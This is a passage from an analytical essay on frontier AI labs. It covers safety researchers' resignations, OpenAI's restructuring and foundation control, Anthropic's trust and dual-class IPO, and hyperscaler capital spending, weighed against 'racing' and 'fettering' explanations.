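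The refusals are harder to excuse, because even if OpenAI was saving most of the chips for the fourth year, they would have come too late for experiments that the second year's work depended on. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account.

They also said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors voted to fire Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, an internal power struggle explains part of the shortage, so competition with other labs explains less of it.

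Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations in mid-May 2024, just after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. A few days later, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI moved their team's remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Altman and Brockman replied that they wanted to raise safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and to emphasize testing models under development over theories about future ones.

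That is a defensible research strategy, since nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence. It also fits Lovely's prediction that labs will do the safety work that helps them compete. Testing the next product makes it easier to sell, whereas the Superalignment team was trying to protect people from systems that did not exist.

### What leavers were free to say

For several days after Leike's two-word announcement, outsiders wondered why so few former employees would explain what was happening. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, found the reason in OpenAI's exit agreement. Anyone who signed it promised never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose the equity they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars.

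Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, The Decoder reports. OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Leaked documents then showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo. Altman may not have read the papers, but he is still responsible for signing them. OpenAI promised to leave vested equity alone and to release former staff from their promises not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

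A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, so the silence of people who left before May 2024 is weak evidence that they were content. But the agreement's ban on criticism doesn't explain praise, such as Sutskever's statement on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial".

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. *A Right to Warn* argues that the labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little obligation to disclose it. It also argues that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involve nothing illegal.

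They asked the labs to accept four principles:

- A lab should not ban criticism about risks or punish it by taking away someone's equity.
- Employees should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Employees should be free to raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- A lab should not retaliate against someone who discloses confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

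The signatories gave no example of a dangerous model or a skipped test, perhaps because of their confidentiality agreements. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo says that OpenAI's staff "are recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI. He was in a position to know, but this is his judgement, and outsiders can't check it as they could check a claim that OpenAI skipped a test.

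### The reasons on record

The table sorts eight departures by the reasons that each person gave. "Secrecy" includes limits on what staff could publish.

| Person | Left | Work | Stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance, OpenAI | Lost trust in its leaders to handle AGI; racing; pressure on research about risks | Haste, secrecy |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Chief scientist, OpenAI | No complaint; looking forward to his next project | Other |
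| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Alignment, OpenAI | Products put ahead of safety; too few chips | Commercial direction, resources |
| Suchir Balaji | August 2024 | AI research, OpenAI | Use of copyrighted material | Other |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | AGI readiness, OpenAI | Limits on publishing; wish for independence; much of his work done | Secrecy, other |
| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | AGI readiness, OpenAI | Team dissolved; no place for her work | Commercial direction |
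| Joshua Achiam | July 2026 | Chief futurist, OpenAI | No specific reason; could pursue the mission elsewhere | Other |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Model training, Anthropic | Labs racing towards superintelligence | Haste |

Only Kokotajlo and Coxon complained directly of haste. Coxon worked on training models rather than on a safety team, but his complaint most closely matches the racing diagnosis. He had worked at both leading labs and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as careful.

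Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. The left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. But the size of the audience adds nothing to the evidence, and the published accounts of his posts don't mention any particular safety test that either lab cut short.

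Brundage's departure looks much less like a protest. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called his post advising OpenAI's leaders "essentially my dream job" and said most people offered work there should take it. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but the company's limits had become too much for him. He also wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he believed OpenAI's leaders would agree.

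In the same essay, Brundage explains racing better than most of the resignation statements do. He argues that companies cut corners partly because they expect others to and can't tell whether a competitor's safety claims are true or will stay true. He says this is not about OpenAI in particular. His argument suggests that a lab might slow down if it could check what its rivals were doing, as Fudenberg and Koh's model also implies.

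When Brundage left, OpenAI split up his AGI Readiness team. Campbell, who had worked on the team, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she said the company had become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI's lawyers asked her whether developing AI required massive computing power like that supplied by Microsoft. She replied that commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer is hard to reconcile with the experience of the Superalignment team, whose plan depended on vast computing power that somebody would have had to pay for.

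Some of Brundage's projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Achiam. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职*, Lü Qian's (2026) article for Yicai, reports that OpenAI dissolved that team in February 2026 and made Achiam chief futurist, a post in which he no longer reviewed products before launch. Lü presents his resignation that July as typical of an exodus of safety staff, but counting it as a protest would contradict Achiam's own statements. He gave no complaint as his reason for leaving, and two months earlier he had been among the witnesses who disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit, according to *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026).

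What happened to the teams is better evidence than why any one person left. In 21 months, OpenAI broke up three groups that worked on the long-term effects of AI, each time moving the remaining staff elsewhere in the company. Safety researchers who work alongside product engineers may catch more faults, because they see a model earlier. They may also find it harder to object to a launch date when their own manager is responsible for meeting it.

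### How far to trust the leavers

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports the best-known count of departures, which comes from Kokotajlo. He said that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", though he admitted he could not speak for everyone who left.

Goldman gives no departure rate for OpenAI's other staff to compare with the loss of 14 people out of 30. If, hypothetically, a fifth of all employees left over the same period, a group of 30 would lose six people on average, and losing 14 would be striking. If two-fifths left, it would lose 12 on average, and 14 would be unremarkable. OpenAI was losing other senior people too: chief technology officer Mira Murati, the chief research officer and a vice president of research all announced their exits on one day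 in September 2024, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026).

Counts of departures can also mix dismissals with resignations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* includes Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Such a dismissal may be evidence about secrecy at a lab, but it is not a resignation over safety.

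Departing staff choose whether to speak publicly, which can make alarm among them look more or less common than it is. If 40 people leave a lab and the public hears ten warnings, those ten may be the only ones who are alarmed, or another twenty may be alarmed but keeping quiet to protect their shares. A reader can't tell which from the number of warnings.

Safety teams also attract people who already believe AI could be catastrophic. Several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered such fears overblown when Goldman wrote. A sceptic can reasonably discount a safety researcher's forecast of extinction, but has less reason to doubt a report that managers refused a request for chips.

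Former employees can have financial reasons to stay quiet or to speak. Kokotajlo's criticism is more credible because he was prepared to lose a large amount of money to make it. Todor Markov's credibility is harder to judge. In April 2025 he was one of twelve former OpenAI employees behind a court brief in Musk's lawsuit, and he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff, Fortune (2025) reported. By then he worked for Anthropic, which benefits when people distrust OpenAI. His statement may still be true, but this is a reason to look for support from someone with different interests.

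Coxon had such support. Nolan reports that two senior Anthropic researchers who had not resigned agreed with much of what Coxon wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so its employees had good reason to avoid alarming investors.

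By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Not all of them had resigned in protest. Their request bears directly on the racing diagnosis because it is good evidence that many staff would slow down if all the labs did. The labs might still refuse because, unlike their researchers, they would have to explain a slowdown to shareholders.

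Resignations may also change what the labs do. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of several frontier labs publicly called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned. The timing doesn't prove that he persuaded them, because the summer's hacking incidents had already put them under pressure.

### Shortage for safety, money for new labs

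Development fettering predicts that researchers will leave because owners halt promising research, and the Superalignment team nearly fits that prediction. Its members could name the research they wanted to do, and OpenAI had the chips for it. Knowledge of how to control a model is also a productive force in Marx's sense, so a lab can build models very quickly while hindering the development of the knowledge needed to use them safely.

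The example is limited because Kahn's sources blamed managers and did not say that investors had demanded the refusals or which projects got the chips instead. If OpenAI used the chips to train its next model before a rival could, the shortage was a result of racing. If it used them to serve paying customers, it diverted resources from safety research for profit, which is closer to the fettering diagnosis. Leike's phrase about "shiny products" is consistent with both explanations.

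Use fettering predicts complaints about whom the models serve, but few of the departing staff made any. Brundage came closest. He warned that a growing gap between free and paid AI might divide people into "cognitive haves and have-nots", and he thought useful applications were spreading too slowly. He gave neither as a reason for leaving.

Several people who left OpenAI went on to start new AI companies, which counts against the fettering diagnosis. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic. An owner who shelves a promising idea can't easily stop a famous researcher from finding new investors for similar work, so the supply of capital makes it harder for any one lab to hold the technology back.

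The same supply of capital can make a race worse. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, adding teams makes all of them less careful, even though none has become greedier. A researcher who leaves a reckless lab to start a careful one may therefore add to the pressure that made the first lab reckless. All teams in the model are alike, so it leaves out any benefit of the new lab being more careful than the old one.

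Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved to Anthropic. Their moves didn't add a competitor, and OpenAI's loss of safety researchers was partly a transfer within the industry. Brundage planned to work at a nonprofit instead. Investors have much more reason to fund a new lab that might overtake OpenAI than to fund research on how to regulate it.

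## Has investor control replaced nonprofit control at the frontier labs?

Investors fund new labs because they hope to profit, but OpenAI's founders first tried to do without them. In 2015 they set it up as a Delaware nonprofit corporation to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can take its surplus as profit or vote out its directors for earning too little. Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

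The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but the nonprofit eventually received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 they created a company beneath it that could take investors' money and give employees a share in the profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on who sat on that board. Investors' returns were also capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

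Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. On paper, the founders could raise private money without giving investors control of the lab.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They had the legal authority to do this, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

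Microsoft did this without a seat on the board. It had jobs to offer and ran the data centres OpenAI depended on. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale.

A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the directors removed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Even by her account, they were trying to oversee the company, not to stop a particular model. The crisis is therefore evidence that a board with full legal control could not replace the chief executive once the staff and the main supplier of computing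 power objected, but it is not an example of investors overruling a pause.

### The plan that two states changed

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure. In December 2024 the company published a plan to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have given up control in return for shares, and spent its wealth on causes such as health and education. OpenAI said investors providing such large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some investors had made restructuring a term of their contracts. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could cut a huge planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of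 2025.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had been reviewing OpenAI's plans together since October 2024. After pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings approved the revised plan that October, and OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, which replaced the capped investments with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the rest.

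The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, but whether it got a good deal depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old ceilings would have let investors take the first $1 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules but gets $130 billion from a 26 percent stake. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules but gets $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The foundation can also claim extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow that gap. The foundation is therefore better off under the new rules if OpenAI has ordinary success, and worse off if it has the enormous success the founders designed the ceiling for.

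The foundation controls the company through special Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI also agreed that the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. The two states obtained several promises about safety:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
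- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission.

These powers are real, but they have gaps. The foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N shares. California's right to notice would give the state time to go to court, but it is not a veto. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange it. Most of the foundation's directors can therefore also sit on the board they supervise. OpenAI promised to train them annually in their duties, which seems a weak remedy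 for that conflict.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors tried to impose their judgement in 2023, but what happened to them tends to support his point.

The foundation also lost a power over Microsoft, because an independent panel must now verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies such a claim or until 2030, whichever comes first, as Fortune (2025) reports. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

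### Musk's lawsuit and Musk's company

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he helped fund into a business for private gain. A jury rejected the $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict defeated the most prominent legal challenge to OpenAI's restructuring, but the jurors did not have to decide which kind of owner makes AI safer.

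By the end of that month, OpenAI had overcome a major obstacle to going public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s opening bid* reports that Altman played down the idea of a race with Anthropic to go public. Under the agreement with California, the foundation would still appoint the directors after OpenAI went public, as long as it kept its Class N shares.

Musk's own AI company, xAI, was less committed to a public mission. He registered it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Musk stayed in charge as xAI merged with his social network, X, in 2025 and with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026.

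### Anthropic's trust and flotation

Anthropic was never a nonprofit. Its founders made it a Delaware public benefit corporation but thought this was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that customers and suppliers can bargain with the company, but the general public, which would suffer from a catastrophe, cannot. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

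The founders' solution was a trust with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the stages in which that number rose. The trust now elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic said the trust could ensure that its leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, "rather than prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". The trust was therefore at least intended as a remedy for reckless racing.

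Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the company and some existing holders had sold 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026).

Buyers of Anthropic's public shares got very little say in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no right to profits. The public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9 percent. Anthropic warned that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*,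 2026). The founders keep this power even if they give away nearly all their other shares. They lose it only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the Class F share.

The founders' share determines who fills the three board seats that the trust does not, whereas in 2023 Anthropic had created a seat for its newer investors to fill. The flotation therefore reduced investors' formal power even as it raised a record sum from them. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the extra votes were meant to protect the founders from shareholder pressure.

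But the founders are also the people the trust is supposed to oversee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership supports this view. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, but the four in office in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. They may be good judges of how a company behaves, but they would need someone else to tell them whether a model was safe.

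The table shows who holds formal control at four labs. Google DeepMind has the most conventional control structure. Its founders asked Google for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

| Lab | Legal form | Who chooses the directors | Position of outside investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | The foundation | Microsoft had about 27 percent in October 2025 but appoints nobody |
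| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | The trust chooses four and the founders three | Amazon has 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, without general votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Musk, through his control of SpaceX | They own shares in SpaceX as a whole |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | Google's parent company, whose founders hold most of the votes | They own shares in the parent company |

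Outside investors do not choose most of the directors at any of these labs. Formal control belongs to a foundation, a trust and a few founders.

### Money without votes

Formal control may matter less than who funds the lab. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that seven companies bought Anthropic shares privately at the time of the flotation, and five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity. Their shares carry no general vote, but several of the companies have contracts that give them other kinds of power. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. AMD agreed to provide money as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Other terms govern what happens if Anthropic misses its rent. Zinner notes that none of this shows a supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

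A supplier might not need to appoint a lab's directors to constrain their decisions. Labs order computing capacity years ahead and have to pay for it whether or not they have a new model to sell. For example, a lab that earned $60 billion a year and owed its suppliers $50 billion could not cover the bill if a long safety delay cost it a quarter of its revenue. Its directors would have to borrow, raise more money or end the delay, even if a nonprofit had appointed all of them.

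This pressure depends on how much a lab has promised to spend, so changing the lab's legal form would not remove it. A lab with plenty of cash can resist the pressure for longer. The flotation may therefore have made Anthropic more independent, since the company can now pay its suppliers with money from shareholders who can't vote out its directors.

### Was the nonprofit the fetter?

If the racing diagnosis is right, labs should trade control for the money they need to keep up. OpenAI's December 2024 plan fits that prediction well. Delaware senator Chris Coons praised the version that finally went through for giving OpenAI "the flexibility it needs to compete" (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). But OpenAI did not carry out the original plan, and Anthropic's founders increased their power while raising more money than ever.

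Development fettering explains this case less well. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the nonprofit was the relation of production that held back its productive forces, and investor ownership removed the obstacle. A Marxist would expect capitalist property to be the fetter. The episode looks more like a small example of G. A. Cohen's theory that property relations change in ways that allow the productive forces to grow.

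OpenAI's explanation, though, combines two limits: the ceiling on profits and the nonprofit's control. The 2024 plan would have removed both, but the attorneys general let OpenAI remove only the ceiling. By March 2026 it had still raised $122 billion in a single round, and later that year investors were eager to buy Anthropic shares that gave them almost no power. Investors evidently wanted unlimited profits much more than votes. The ceiling may well have been a fetter, but OpenAI did not have to end nonprofit control to raise the money.

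A sceptic could read the same evidence as a sign that investors might accept the foundation's powers only because they don't expect it to use them. That would be a reasonable guess after November 2023, and if it is right, their willingness to invest supports Weissman's view that the control is illusory. If the foundation ever blocked a profitable model, OpenAI's share price would fall sharply if investors had dismissed its powers, but should fall less if they had already allowed for some risk of a veto.

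Marxists can also reply that the ceiling was an obstacle only because the money for chips belonged to people who wanted more than 100 times their investment, or at least more than the lower ceilings of later rounds. A government that paid for AI research as governments pay for particle accelerators would not have asked for a return. OpenAI's history therefore supports only the conclusion that investors would pay for far more computing power than donors would. It provides no evidence about how investors compare with a public funder, and the argument for development fettering depends on that comparison.

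It is also a weak test of Cohen's theory, which concerns how whole societies organise production. Even as a pure nonprofit, OpenAI hired its researchers in a competitive market and bought its chips from private companies. It rewrote its articles of association to keep up with other firms, and two elected officials then made it restore part of what it had removed.

### Where the returns lead

Use fettering raises a different objection. Investors whose returns have reached a cap gain nothing from further profit, so the old structure gave OpenAI at least some room to stop pursuing it. Without a cap, investors always gain if the company serves richer customers or sells more to existing ones. Over time, this could lead OpenAI away from uses that do a lot of good but pay badly, such as tutoring in poor countries.

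OpenAI can reply that the foundation still appoints the directors and has become one of the richest charities in the world. The foundation's first commitment was $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against the risks of AI. If the company neglects a use of AI because it is unprofitable, the foundation can fund it. Under the agreement with California, the foundation can also use the company's models and staff for free, within reason.

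But the endowment gives the foundation a financial interest in growth, which Anthropic's trustees don't have. If a delay reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 5 percent, a 26 percent stake would lose $6.5 billion. That money could pay for a great deal of medical research, so a director could sincerely believe that an earlier release was better for humanity. When the company's directors decide about safety, they must ignore shareholders' finances, including the foundation's, since it is a shareholder too. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary business decisions.

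So far this is a worry about incentives. Showing fettering by the standard set earlier would require an example of a safe and useful application that OpenAI could have provided but its investors blocked. No such example came up in the arguments over the restructuring, which were about who would control the company and what the charity was owed.

### Safety decisions before and after

OpenAI's record did not get clearly worse after October 2025, though a decline would be expected if the restructuring had made the company less careful. The rushed tests of GPT-4o and the Superalignment team's shortage of chips happened while the nonprofit had full control and profits were capped. The unfinished checks on GPT-5.5 came after the restructuring, but so did the pauses in training and the delays to Astra and GPT-6.1.

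OpenAI's most costly acts of restraint therefore came after it had removed its cap on profits. The new structure may not explain them, since the models had become far more dangerous by then and the Hugging Face break-in had put OpenAI under scrutiny. The best evidence that the foundation's powers work would be a release that the Safety and Security Committee stopped against management's wishes, but no such case is publicly known. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, the company's own head of safety systems explained why.

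Legal form looks even less important in a comparison of the labs. The three labs whose safety documents were late or missing in 2025 had very different owners. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, Google DeepMind was part of a listed company, and xAI was a private company that had given up its public benefit status.

Anthropic's case is the most telling, because its founders designed the trust to resist commercial pressure. In February 2026, nine months before it had any public shareholders, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to the same month. The trustees may have accepted the company's argument about competitors, but that argument would have been just as strong under any owner. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself.

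## Does spending of hundreds of billions of dollars refute the fettering diagnosis?

AI that can improve itself would need enormous numbers of chips, and the labs' parents and partners are buying them at a rate that seems to contradict the claim that capitalism holds AI back. Companies record most of this spending as capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply. The largest spenders are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta train their own large models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent computing power to labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

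### What the companies have spent

Charles Fitzgerald has added up this spending for ten years on his blog, Platformonomics. The table's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the blog's *Follow the CAPEX* (2024), those for 2024 from *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), and those for 2025 from *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The last row gives the companies' guidance at the end of October 2026, from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

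| Year | Amazon | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 67.1 | 28.4 | 31.5 | about 32 | about 159 |
| 2023 | 53.7 | 41.2 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 155 |
| 2024 | 83.9 | 75.6 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 251 |
| 2025 | 134.7 | 118.0 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 416 |
| 2026 (guidance) | 220 | 170 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

The 2022 figures for Amazon and Microsoft are calculated from the changes Fitzgerald reports for 2023. Meta's is the $159 billion total in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* minus the other three companies' spending. Vanguard's chart doesn't name its companies, but its totals for 2023 and 2025 almost exactly match these four companies' combined spending.

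Not all of the money goes to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion the company spent in 2025. Alphabet's data centres run Search and YouTube as well as Gemini. The 2026 row is partly a forecast, since the four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September.

The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, and the consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion. For comparison, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts all US business investment, from office buildings to software, at $4.3 trillion a year.

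The boom had not yet begun in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, when the four companies together spent slightly less than in 2022. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its spending by 45 percent. Google had declared a "code red" but raised its spending by only 2 percent, and Amazon cut back.

According to Fitzgerald, Google had been skimping on infrastructure to please Wall Street. Its capital expenditure fell to 10 percent of revenue in 2021, the lowest share in nine years. This is some of the best evidence for development fettering at any of the labs, because Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had plenty of cash to build on it. Google was also keeping its servers for longer, though, so it may have needed fewer new ones. Its spending rose by 63 percent in 2024 and 74 percent in 2025, once it had a serious rival, so if shareholder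 pressure had been the fetter, competition removed it within about a year.

### Money spent and money announced

Announcements are a much worse guide to actual spending than company accounts. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle launched Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of AI data centres. Six months later, the company running it had not made a deal to build any of them, according to PYMNTS's *Stargate Dials Back Near-Term Goal Amid Disagreement Over Data Center Sites*.

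Construction did then begin. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by a research group that tracks data centres partly through satellite images, found 0.6 gigawatts running at Abilene, Texas, in April 2026. It found six more US sites under construction and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. At that rate, the working part of Stargate was worth roughly $25 billion in April, or 5 percent of the headline sum. Builders had spent more on the unfinished sites, but no models were being trained there yet. One of these sites, in Milam County, Texas, still had no power for its chips in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, which projects a cost of $32.5 billion for 0.86 gigawatts.

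Companies also change their plans after announcing them. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI reportedly dropped plans to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts (TechRadar, *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*). DigiBangla Tech's *OpenAI, Oracle Drop Data Center Expansion Plan in Texas ‘Stargate’ Project* (2026), which relays Reuters, attributes the decision to funding constraints and OpenAI's changing demand forecasts. OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere. If Katti is right, the cancellation did not reduce OpenAI's total planned capacity.

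Then in August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). At $41 billion per gigawatt, that campus would cost $410 billion to build. Adding this to Stargate's $500 billion gives more than $900 billion, but may count some of the same buildings twice. Texas as a whole had $89.5 billion of data centres actually under construction that month, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*.

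### Who pays for it

Until recently the big technology companies could pay for data centres with their earnings from advertising, software and cloud services, but that is ending. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the capital expenditure of the four companies and Oracle will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Fitzgerald finds that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. Free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter. Alphabet has also promised its suppliers $924 billion in future purchases.

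The companies are covering part of the gap with arrangements that keep debt out of their own accounts. Meta put a $27 billion group of data centres in Louisiana into a separate company and kept a 20 percent share. Other investors supplied most of the money. Meta leases the buildings and guarantees the investors a return if it doesn't renew. It can therefore report less debt while keeping much of the risk. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such deals "obscure contingent obligations", which are bills that fall due only if something goes wrong.

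OpenAI often doesn't own the chips it uses. SoftBank owns those planned for Milam County, and Oracle owns those for New Mexico, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. OpenAI pays to use them, and its spending commitments can be very large compared with its income. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (Timcke, 2026) points out that OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle when OpenAI itself was worth $300 billion. Its revenue at the time was about $12 billion a year.

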